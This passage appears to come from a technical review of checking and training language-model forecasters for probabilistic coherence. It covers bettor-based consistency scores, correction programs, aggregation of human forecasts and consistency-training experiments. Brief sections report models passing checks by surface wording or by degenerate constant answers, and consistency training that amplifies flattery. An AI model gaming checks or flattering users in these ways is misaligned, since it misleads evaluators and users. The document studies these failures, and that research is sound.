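1. writes logically related questions, such as the negation or a paraphrase;
2. asks the model for a probability for each one;
3. finds the bettor's best final prices;
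4. returns the final price of the original question.

When the program applies several checks in turn, it gives the running forecast more weight after each one, in proportion to the number of answers that forecast already reflects, so that the last check doesn't dominate.

This program can still be inconsistent, even on the checks it uses, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the program combines 50% and 60% and returns about 55%. For the paraphrase, it generates the next paraphrase, combines 60% and 70%, and returns about 65%, so the two corrected answers are still about ten points apart.

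The remedy is to apply the program to its own output. After two rounds, the answer to the original question is about 60% and reflects all three wordings. After four rounds, it is an average of five wordings on the log-odds scale, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The answer to the paraphrase then depends on the second to sixth wordings, so the two answers have four of their five wordings in common. Paleka and colleagues prove that the contradiction disappears in the limit if the model's answers converge as the rewording continues. If each rewording raised the log-odds by the same amount, the gap between the two answers would never close.

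Negation should work better than paraphrase, because the negation of a negation is usually close to the original question. Most other checks need a second, randomly chosen question, so the program and the test will rarely use the same set of questions. Repeating the conditional checks would produce questions such as the probability of A given "B given C", which has no meaning in probability theory.

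Cost is another limit. One round of all ten checks takes 49 language-model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500 per question. They therefore tested only four versions, on questions drawn from the news. The table gives the average log-market scores and the Brier score after four rounds. Lower is better for all of them.

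| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| AND | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| BUT | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
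| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. Correcting for negation cut the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 9%, but roughly doubled the violations of BUT and the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the AND check, so a shift towards 50% would explain the results on BUT and the conditional check but not the much worse result on AND.

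The expected-evidence version is the most encouraging, because the average score improved on all ten checks and the Brier score fell. Paleka and colleagues had expected this, since each round uses a new related question to adjust the forecast. But nearly all of the accuracy gain came in the first round, and the experiment doesn't show that the betting calculation was responsible. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the program with a model that considers the same related questions before answering. Until someone does, the evidence is weak either way, since two versions improved accuracy and two worsened it, all with one old model. They concluded that the gains in accuracy were not reliable.

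The dominance theorem doesn't contradict these results, because the program returns only one forecast from each corrected set.

### Correcting pairs and lists of rival answers

Dragonevskiy tried a simpler correction that needs no extra questions. He took a small language model's probabilities for 206 pairs of real-world claims and replaced each pair of probabilities with the nearest coherent pair, using the linear program that computes the profit per unit staked. For a pair, this gives the same correction as minimizing ordinary distance. Accuracy, the share of claims judged correctly, rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that put the same claim in two formats.

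A model that gives both a claim and its negation more than 50% is always right about exactly one of them. After the correction, it is right about both if it gave the true one the higher probability, and wrong about both otherwise. The gain on negations therefore requires only that the model give the true statement the higher probability in more than half of such pairs.

Asking about one claim in two formats gives the correction less information. When the two answers fall on opposite sides of 50%, the correction adopts the side of the more confident one. This helps only if the more confident answer is usually right, and for this model it was right about half the time on these pairs. The drop is at most 13 of the 412 claims, so it may also be luck.

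The fall in accuracy is compatible with the theorem, which concerns squared error. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 55% in one format and 30% in the other. The correction changes both to 42.5%. The total squared error falls from 0.69 to 0.66, but both probabilities are now below 50%, so the model gets both answers wrong instead of one.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a similar idea for factual questions with many possible answers. Their method asks the model to propose rivals to its answer and rate its confidence in each one separately, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers. In the earlier example of two birth years at 60% each, both fall to 50%. A second model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. If the total is below 100%, the method leaves the confidence unchanged, since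 the right answer may be missing from the list. The final estimate is the average of the resulting confidence and the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

The method's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers) was lower than the best alternative's by 0.077 and 0.092 on two sets of short factual questions and by 0.055 on a set of biographies. It also did better with 10 calls to the model than sampling alone did with 100. Half of the estimate comes from sampling, so the division can't explain all of the improvement.

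Dividing each forecast by the total doesn't generally give the nearest coherent point, so it can make forecasts worse. Suppose a model gives 90% and 30% to two answers, exactly one of which is right. Division gives 75% and 25%, while the nearest coherent pair is 80% and 20%. If the first answer is right, the total squared error is 0.10 before the correction, 0.125 after division and 0.08 at the nearest pair. When forecasts must add up to 100%, subtracting the same amount from each is safer, as long as none falls below zero.

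### Correcting and weighting human forecasters

Years earlier, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues had applied the same geometry to people's forecasts in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. They analysed five sets of forecasts by business students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, 24 of which were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

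The method uses the coherent approximation principle, which replaces a panel's forecasts with the coherent set that differs least from them. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls this idea "minimal mutilation". Finding the exact solution can take too long for large panels, so Predd and colleagues corrected one small group of forecasts at a time, such as a conjunction and its two parts, and cycled through the groups until the forecasts stopped changing. Each step lowers the total squared error whichever outcome occurs, for the same geometric reason as before. Correcting the largest panel, which had 1,598 distinct events, took about ten seconds on a desktop computer of the time, compared with hours for an earlier method. The result may still contain contradictions that involve more than one group.

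The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Subject | People | Uncorrected | Each person corrected separately | Simple average of the panel | Panel combined and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
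| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

By the theorem, correcting each person's forecasts must help, so the useful finding is the size of the gain, which ranges from 0.021 to 0.061. These gains are much larger than a typical language model could get from correcting negation pairs, probably because most of the questions were combinations and people make large errors on those. Even after correction, the students' share-price forecasts were worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

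A second measure is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. It is better evidence because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will improve. Correcting each person's forecasts separately raised it in all five sets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices. Combining the panel's forecasts as well lowered it again in four of the five.

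A panel's combined forecasts can need correcting even if each member is coherent. If one person gives A a 30% chance and another forecasts only "A and B", at 40%, the combined forecasts contradict each other, because A and B can't be more likely than A alone. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) handles this case, so experts can skip questions they don't feel able to answer.

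Later work also used incoherence to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) gives more weight to more credible judges when it corrects the panel's forecasts. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) bases each forecaster's weight on how incoherent their answers to related questions are. Such weights are useful because researchers can calculate them before anyone knows the outcomes.

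Forecasts from several language models could also be averaged with more weight on the coherent models. Suppose one model gives an event 70% and its negation 30%, while another gives them 40% and 90%. The correction changes the second model's forecasts to 25% and 75%. A simple average of the two forecasts for the event is then 47.5%, but if the coherent model counts four times as much, the average is 61%. This weighting should improve accuracy if incoherent models are also less accurate, as they were in the comparisons of fifteen forecasters.

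The weights should also depend on BUT and the conditional check, because otherwise a model that answers 50% to everything would get the highest weight.

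## Training models to be consistent

Correcting forecasts after the fact requires extra questions for every answer. Training could instead adjust the model's weights so that its answers in separate sessions are consistent. The bettor's sure profit is a suitable training signal because it can be calculated without knowing how the forecast events turned out.

### How the bettor's stakes become a training signal

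Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. Andrews proposes adding the bettor's sure profit per unit staked to the loss as a penalty. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. The bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each, for a sure profit of 0.10. Lowering either probability by one point cuts the profit by half a point, so the penalty pushes both down equally until they total 100%.

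In general, if $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on event $E_i$ in the best book, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = -b_i$$

wherever the best book is unique. Training therefore raises the price of each ticket the bettor buys and lowers the price of each ticket the bettor sells, in proportion to the stakes. In the earlier stock example, it would raise the probabilities of the two narrow ranges and lower that of the wide one by the same amount. The other eleven answers would get no correction at that step.

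The log-market score grows with the square of a small gap between the total probability and 100%, so its gradient shrinks as the gap closes. By contrast, the gradient of the profit per unit staked is as large at a total of 101% as at 150%. The constant gradient helps to remove small contradictions, but the total will jump back and forth around 100% unless the training steps shrink.

If the researcher reads forecasts from token probabilities, training can adjust the weights directly to reduce the sure profit, because those probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. A model that writes its forecast as a number needs reinforcement learning, which makes replies with high rewards more likely. The researcher subtracts the sure profit from the reward.

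Training on outcomes also penalizes incoherence, but only weakly, because the extra squared error from probabilities that sum to 110% is tiny compared with the chance variation in a single outcome. The bettor's profit avoids this noise because it is the same whatever happens.

However, a model can avoid the penalty on negation pairs by answering 50% to everything, or by giving false claims 100% and their negations 0%. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training on relations between answers in general, and they always combine the consistency condition with an ordinary loss on true answers to prevent such solutions. They describe three methods: allowing only parameters that satisfy the condition exactly, adding a weighted penalty for violations to the loss, and finding the nearest answers that satisfy the condition and training the model towards them. The third method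 amounts to training a model on its own corrected forecasts.

### Training on outcomes alone

Some training for accuracy improves consistency as a side effect. OpenForecaster-8B, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, began as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most of the questions are open-ended, such as who will hold an office by a certain date. The model gives one guess and a probability $q$ that the guess is right, and earns

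$$2-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if it is right}, \qquad -q^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

Nothing in this reward compares two answers. The developers then ran both models on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | Qwen3-8B, log-market score | OpenForecaster-8B, log-market score | Change | Change in frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
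| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| AND | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| OR | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| AND-OR | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| BUT | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| All checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

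In its main text, the paper reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but its check-by-check results support only 15% and 4%. The biggest gains were on the AND and consequence checks, which are inequalities and already had low scores.

Consistency on the negation check got worse, perhaps because the model learned to give low probabilities. Guesses on open-ended questions are usually wrong (in one of the developers' tests, Qwen3-8B was right 19% of the time), so the reward favours small values of $q$. If a model multiplies all its probabilities by 0.8, AND-OR and BUT still hold, but an event at 60% and its negation at 40% become 48% and 32%, which sum to only 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, because scaling down probabilities would also break the conditional check, which improved. The published scores don't show whether the probabilities of events and their negations summed to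 more or less than 100%.

### Training against the best possible bettor

Dragonevskiy included the sure profit in the training loss. He trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps each, with the control copies learning only to answer yes-or-no questions about real-world facts. He trained the others the same way, but added a penalty equal to the largest sure profit a bettor could make with two tickets. The bettor could trade a claim against its negation, or a claim in the Russian yes-or-no format against the same claim in the English true-or-false format. Because each book had only two tickets, Dragonevskiy did not need to search for the best bets.

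On claims the model had not seen in training, the median negation profit was 0.237 before training. It rose to 0.331 in the control copies and fell to 0.003 in the penalised copies. The control copies' accuracy on facts also rose, from 55% to 86%, so ordinary training can make a model more contradictory even as it gets more facts right.

The penalised copies averaged only 79% on facts, and two of the four runs collapsed, dropping to chance on questions that require chaining comparisons, such as who is oldest if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl. Some collapsed answers were all 50%. Others were extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth, such as 2% for "Paris is the capital of France" and 98% for its negation. A bettor can't profit from either pattern. One of the four runs achieved what Dragonevskiy wanted, with a negation profit of 0.006 and 85.5% of facts correct.

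His next experiment added a Brier term for claims with known truth values:

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p-t)^2,$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\mu$ is 0.5. The negation of a true claim has $t = 0$. Claims about made-up objects had no target, because 50% is the honest answer to them. He reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.3, ran ten copies, and kept the best version from each run, judged on separate validation questions.

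| Training | Negation profit (median) | Profit between formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
| Facts, Brier term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The 1.6-point lead in accuracy over the control is within the noise, since individual runs varied by about three points. It is still reasonable evidence that the penalty did not reduce accuracy much. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, the minimum set in advance. Four more runs with $\lambda$ back at 1 were also accurate, so the weaker penalty wasn't essential. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Brier term on stability from that of keeping the best version of each run.

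The third row of the table comes from a later test of how much the bettor contributed. Dragonevskiy reports that the Brier term alone cut the negation profit by a factor of 2.4 and that the bettor cut it by a further factor of 80. In absolute terms, the Brier term produced 58% of the total fall (0.164 of 0.281). This is unsurprising, because a model that learns to give a true claim 100% and its negation 0% has learned to make the two probabilities add up to 100%. The bettor's contribution is clearest in the average gap between formats, which the Brier term alone didn't reduce and which fell from about 27 percentage points to 8 when the bettor was added.

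Dragonevskiy repeated the comparison on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with six runs for each kind of training. The mean profit between formats halved, from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the control. The median negation profit rounded to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, which is equivalent to a pair's probabilities missing a total of 100% by 15 points on average. Most pairs therefore became almost perfectly consistent, while a minority kept large contradictions that the median doesn't show.

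Training was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs dropped to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability standard. In two of the four control runs, the best version was the untrained model, because training on facts alone harmed consistency more than it helped accuracy. In a follow-up with only two runs per setting, either halving $\lambda$ to 0.15 or raising $\mu$ to 0.8 prevented collapse. Developers will probably need to retune both weights for each model size.

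Dragonevskiy set pass thresholds before his main runs but kept them in his own files instead of an outside registry. Nobody has independently repeated the experiments.

### Training a second model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues kept their GPT-5.1 forecaster unchanged and trained a second model to revise its forecasts. The forecaster answers each question and about six related ones written by Claude Opus 4.7, and gives reasons for and against. The second model, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the group and answers yes or no to each question. Its token probabilities become the revised forecasts.

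The loss has three parts with almost equal weights:

- the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes are known;
- the squared distance between the revised forecasts and GPT-5.1's;
- the inconsistency, which is the squared miss from 100% for negations and sets of alternatives, plus a penalty when a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

For a negation pair, the squared miss is four times the square of the profit per unit staked, so it measures the same incoherence as the bettor's profit. The distance term keeps forecasts on the invented questions from drifting to whatever values satisfy the logic most easily. Outcomes can't do this because most of these questions have no recorded outcomes.

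Yuan and colleagues trained on ForecastBench questions from March 2025 to February 2026 and tested on the 1,587 questions that had revealed GPT-5.1's contradictions, all of which appeared after the Qwen model was released. Market and data questions count equally in the averages. The revised figures are means over three training runs.

| | GPT-5.1 | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
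| Negation, squared error | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Sets of alternatives, squared error | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Nested events, average violation | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The root-mean-square deviation from 100% fell from 22 points to 7 for negations and from 47 to 15 for sets of alternatives, so the revised forecasts are much better but still far from coherent. Accuracy improved more on market questions (11.1%) than on data questions (7.7%).

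The revision helped most with negated questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.176 on the negations and 0.152 on the originals, although both concern the same events. After revision, the scores were 0.141 on the negations and 0.138 on the originals. The forecaster was apparently worse at questions about whether something will *not* happen, and the second model removed most of the difference.

Yuan and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Its third column combines negations and sets of alternatives.

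| Method | Brier score | Negations and alternatives | Nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No inconsistency term in the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten answers to one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasons, only the forecasts | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
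| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Removing the inconsistency term did not change accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and neither did replacing the related questions with ten separate answers to the same question. The gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from reading several sets of reasons and training on outcomes, while the inconsistency term made the forecasts agree with one another. Without the reasons, the trained model improved the Brier score by about as much as moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent point, which needs no training.

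Yuan and colleagues rightly claim that no alternative matched their method on both accuracy and consistency. But its lead in accuracy over a plain average of ten forecasts (p = 0.21) and over the untrained GPT-5.1 (p = 0.17) could be due to chance. The case for the inconsistency term is that it improved consistency with no detectable loss of accuracy, and consistency matters to someone who has to act on several related forecasts.

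### Other forms of consistency training

Researchers were training models to be coherent before the bettor penalty existed. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which Betz and Richardson showed that self-training improved the coherence of language models built on synthetic text. He also cites a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to reward consistency when training forecasters.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained for consistency over time. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session while reading its own earlier answers. Those answers add no information about the world, so the model's probabilities should form a martingale, meaning they shouldn't move in any predictable direction. If a model's probability for option C averages 40% at the start and 55% after five answers, a bettor can buy a bet on C at 0.40, sell it after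 the fifth answer, and gain 0.15 on average. The price might fall in any one session, so this isn't a Dutch book.

Llama-3.1-8B showed such a drift on commonsense questions, mostly in about the first five answers, and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a loss that penalises the drift, and report much less drift and no drop in accuracy. The loss needs no answer key, but it applies to one question at a time, so it does not require the probabilities of an event and its negation to total 100%.

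*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's description of itself match its behaviour. If a model states a rule for refusing requests and then complies with a request it should refuse under that rule, training can change either the behaviour or the rule, and the reward is the same either way. Similarly, a penalty on contradictory forecasts doesn't favour the more accurate of two answers.

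Consistency training can make a model more prone to flattery. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability, but 90% when the user claims to be sure it will happen. Training the two answers to agree could move both to 90%. Pres and colleagues list this kind of flattery among the faults that consistency training should fix, but they also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which such training amplified it in specially constructed test models.

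### Learning the checks instead of the relations

A model can learn to avoid a penalty for inconsistency without learning what the researcher hoped to teach. If every negation in training begins "It is not the case that", the model can learn to subtract the original statement's probability from 100% whenever it sees those words. It might then still give a 60% chance that a train will be late and a 60% chance that it will be on time.

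Dragonevskiy tested for this with a Russian phrase, "it is false that", that had not appeared in training. The bettor made a median profit of 0.0052 on the new wording from the Phi-3.5 copies trained against it, compared with 0.126 from the control copies. This is good evidence that the training generalized beyond one phrase. But the profit from the trained copies was almost 700 times lower on the familiar wording, at 0.0000076, so part of the gain depended on the wording. The new phrase is also an easy test because, like the familiar one, it is a prefix attached to the same sentence.

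The evidence on transfer between kinds of relation is mixed. Training never penalized Dragonevskiy's Qwen copies for contradictions about transitivity (if A is higher than B and B higher than C, then A is higher than C), but the average profit from them still fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. In his first experiment, the profit on conjunctions, which it didn't train on, stayed at 0.07. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested on the same three kinds of relation, so their results don't show whether conjunctions or conditional forecasts improved. The same model also wrote both their training and test questions.

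One defence is to draw the checks at random from a set too large for the model to memorise. Andrews suggests panels built from atoms, like the stock panels, and a researcher could draw a new one at every training step. He also recommends describing each problem in several ways and penalising differences between the answers, which makes it harder for the model to pass by recognising a phrase. Researchers should reserve some kinds of relation for testing only.

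Andrews also suggests having a second model propose new problems based on where the first has failed. Dragonevskiy built a limited version of this. His learned bettor, a small neural network, divided its stake among eight books, four genuine and four decoys. A decoy paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated claim, so it could never guarantee a profit. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features, such as shared words and negation markers, with no labels for the genuine books. The share of its stake on the genuine books rose from about 50% to 75%. Forecasting models trained against it with the Brier term did about as well as those trained against the exact bettor, with a negation profit of zero and 83.6% of facts correct. They were less reliable on chained comparisons, at 73.5%.

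This bettor chose from a menu, so the experiment doesn't show that a bettor can find new kinds of contradiction in ordinary text. Dragonevskiy generated his claims from templates, so the software could always determine which outcomes were possible and paid nothing for a false relation. In free text, a language model would have to judge the logic, and a bettor seeking large profits would tend to find its mistakes. Questions like the Mars pair with mismatched deadlines would look especially profitable, and the penalty would train the forecaster to read the titles and ignore the deadlines. Somebody would need to check the most profitable books by hand throughout training.

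Scoring a model on known outcomes as well as consistency guards against collapse, as Dragonevskiy's Brier term was meant to do, but only on the subjects those outcomes cover. A model scored on capitals and mountain heights could still give 50% to every question about 2035. For forecasts, it is better to use questions that resolve within weeks, and a term like Yuan and colleagues' that keeps answers close to the original forecasts can cover other questions.

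Training a model on consistency checks also makes its score on them much weaker evidence that its forecasts for 2035 are accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but they tested models that had not been trained on the checks. A trained model may score well only because it has practised them.

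## Whether an arbitrage-free model reasons well

If a bettor searches all of a model's answers to a panel of questions and finds no sure profit, one could conclude that the model reasons well about those questions, or only that its probabilities are consistent with one another.

### The case that it does

Andrews relies on the less obvious half of de Finetti's theorem, which is that if there is no Dutch book, some single probability distribution produces all the answers. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem because it shows that anyone who obeys certain rules behaves as if she had definite beliefs or goals.

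If a model passes a full panel, a critic can object only that its probabilities are inaccurate or that it would contradict itself on other questions.

Passing by luck is also very unlikely. The one-day stock panel has fourteen events but only four ranges, whose probabilities must total 100%, so three numbers determine all fourteen answers and leave eleven equations to satisfy. In the two-day panel, at most 15 numbers determine 52 answers, which leaves at least 37 equations. A model that satisfied them all in 52 separate sessions would have to be doing something systematic, and the simplest explanation is that it forms the same view of the stock each time.

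Paleka and colleagues make a similar argument about their ten checks. They concede that a bad forecaster can pass some by answering 50% to everything, but expect that passing many kinds of check is difficult "without a consistent world model". A trick that satisfies one check will often break another. For example, correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for negation made its conditional forecasts less consistent.

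Andrews extends the argument from beliefs to choices. A theorem about shopping, by the economist Sydney Afriat, implies that if someone buys basket A when B costs no more, and on another day buys B when A is cheaper, no stable preferences can explain both purchases. A later theorem by Echenique and Saito covers investments whose payouts depend on uncertain events. An investor who passes its test acts as if she used the same probabilities and preferences in every choice.

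That would be stronger evidence of good reasoning than a consistent panel, because a model could state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models, but he cites Yamin and colleagues, who found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The theorem guarantees that some distribution fits the answers, but that distribution need not be accurate. Andrews lists this first among his limitations. He warns that a fully consistent model's beliefs could be arbitrary, and recommends using the sure profit as a measurement and a training penalty alongside other signals. Dragonevskiy's example is a coherent flat-earther. A bettor can't make a sure profit from the flat-earther, or from the forecaster certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

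Unlike the flat-earther, a forecaster who gives the same answer to every question has no beliefs, yet she can meet most of Paleka and colleagues' ten conditions. The table is calculated from those conditions and contains no experimental results.

| Answer to every question | Conditions met | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 of 10 | negation |
| 50% | 7 of 10 | BUT, conditional, double conditional |
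| 100% | 8 of 10 | negation, BUT |

A forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies seven of the consistency conditions. Her probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, she gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, and she never makes a consequence less likely than the event that implies it. When two events each have probability 50%, the AND condition allows any probability from 0% to 50% that both happen, and the OR condition allows any probability from 50% to 100% that at least one happens, so her 50% satisfies both. The AND-OR condition holds because the probabilities of the two events add up to 100%, as do her probabilities for "both" and "at least one". The expected-evidence condition holds because her conditional probabilities are both 50%, so their average is also 50%.

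A forecaster who answers 50% to every question fails the BUT check, because 50% for A and 50% for B without A imply 100% for at least one of them. She also fails the conditional check, which requires 25% (50% of 50%) for both events together, and the double conditional check, which requires 12.5% for three events together.

The log-market scores for these failures are 0.170, 0.069 and 0.185, so her average over the ten checks is 0.042, compared with 0.06 for OpenAI's o1-mini. She fails three in ten checks, while o1-mini failed almost half. A rule that ignores the question would therefore have done better on both measures than one of the best reasoning models of late 2024.

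The three checks she fails predicted accuracy best on the news questions. However, on the website questions AND, which she passes, predicted it better than BUT, one of those three.

No constant answer meets all ten conditions, since the negation condition allows only a constant of 50% and the BUT condition allows only 0%. This supports Paleka and colleagues' expectation, but a forecaster needs only slightly more than a constant to pass. If she treats every basic question as an independent toss of a fair coin, she meets all ten conditions exactly. She gives 50% to each event, 25% to both of two events, 75% to at least one, 25% to B without A, 50% to every conditional question, and 12.5% to three events together.

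To do this, she has to understand "and", "or", "not" and "given that", but she doesn't need to know anything about elections or rockets. Her Brier score on the basic questions is 0.25, the same as random guessing. Passing all ten checks, each on its own small group of questions, is therefore good evidence that a model can handle logical words but weak evidence that it has a consistent picture of the world.

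A full panel doesn't rule out ignorance either. A forecaster who gives each of the four stock ranges 25% and gets the other ten answers by addition offers no sure profit. If normalised returns followed a bell curve, her expected Brier score would be about 0.214, compared with 0.205 for someone who knew how often each range occurs. She would be more coherent than all fifteen models in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison but about as inaccurate as the worst of them, which scored 0.216.

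Consistency is even easier when a model sees all the questions at once, and GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost vanished when it did. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about rival answers separately because a model that sees them all can make its confidence add up "via simple arithmetic". They compared their approach with asking for several guesses and their probabilities in a single reply. On trivia questions, the probabilities that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave in a single reply ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time. The figure was 85% when the model judged each candidate separately and the researchers divided each score by the total.

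The two methods in that comparison also differed in readout, because the joint method used written numbers and the separate one used token probabilities. With Google's Gemma-3-4B, both methods scored 79%.

A good reasoner should subtract the chance of rain from 100% to get the chance of a dry day, but a joint query then tests only the subtraction.

### Certainty that looks like coherence

Dragonevskiy found a different kind of empty consistency in his own results. His 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median sure profit of almost zero, so he later examined how confident its answers were. He used the formula

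$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He calls the result informativeness. It is 0 for an answer of 50%, 0.53 for 90%, 0.92 for 99%, and 1 for 0% or 100%.

The model's informativeness was close to 1 on almost every type of question. Even the 10th percentile ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across types, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to an answer of about 5% or 95%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored similarly, while the smallest one mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

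Many of the questions were about made-up objects, for which the forecast should be about 50%. If a model is nearly certain about those too, its confidence doesn't come from knowledge. SmolLM3, the only model from another family, behaved more sensibly. Its informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects than on invented ones for every main type of relation, so its confidence depended on whether the answer was knowable.

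Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models looked more coherent partly because they were more overconfident. He suspects the overconfidence comes from how Qwen's developers trained their models on human feedback. One model from another family is too little evidence to establish that, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

Extreme answers pass many checks automatically, because 100% times 100% is 100%. Matta and colleagues saw the same effect on two-step questions, where confidence in the whole answer should equal the product of the confidence in each step. Written confidence was nearly always close to 100% and differed from that product by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 when confidence was measured as the share of sampled answers that agreed.

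"Informativeness" is a misleading name because the formula measures only confidence. Someone who is certain that Paris is not the capital of France scores 1, and someone who correctly gives a coin toss 50% scores 0. The useful part of Dragonevskiy's check is therefore the comparison between questions whose answers the model could know and questions whose answers it couldn't.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer a second measure, the share of question pairs that receive different confidence. A forecaster who always gives the same confidence scores 0. Qwen3-8B's confidence in its trivia answers scored 0.67, and their corrected version scored 0.998. They add that varied confidence means little without calibration. A forecaster who picked numbers at random would score almost 1.

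### Tests that would tell reasoning from surface agreement

The following tests should distinguish a model that reasons from one that only makes its answers agree. In all of them, the researcher asks each question in a separate session.

| Test | Result that favours reasoning | Result that favours surface agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Relations that no word in the question signals | Rival outcomes total about 100% | Negations add up, but rival outcomes don't |
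| Questions that only look related | The total departs from 100% when the facts require it | The total stays at 100% |
| New wordings of a familiar relation | The sure profit stays low | The profit returns to its level before training |
| Kinds of check kept out of training | These improve too | These stay the same or get worse |
| Confidence on knowable and unknowable questions | High only where the model could know | The same everywhere |
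| Questions that have since resolved | More accurate than someone who knows only the usual frequencies | No more accurate than that |
| Longer chains of inference | The answers fit at every length | The answers fit for two or three steps, then drift apart |

A forecaster who gives every question 50% fails a test in which the questions don't state how they are related. If eight candidates run for one office, she gives each of them 50%, for a total of 400%. The question about one candidate doesn't mention the other seven, so to avoid this she would have to know that only one can win.

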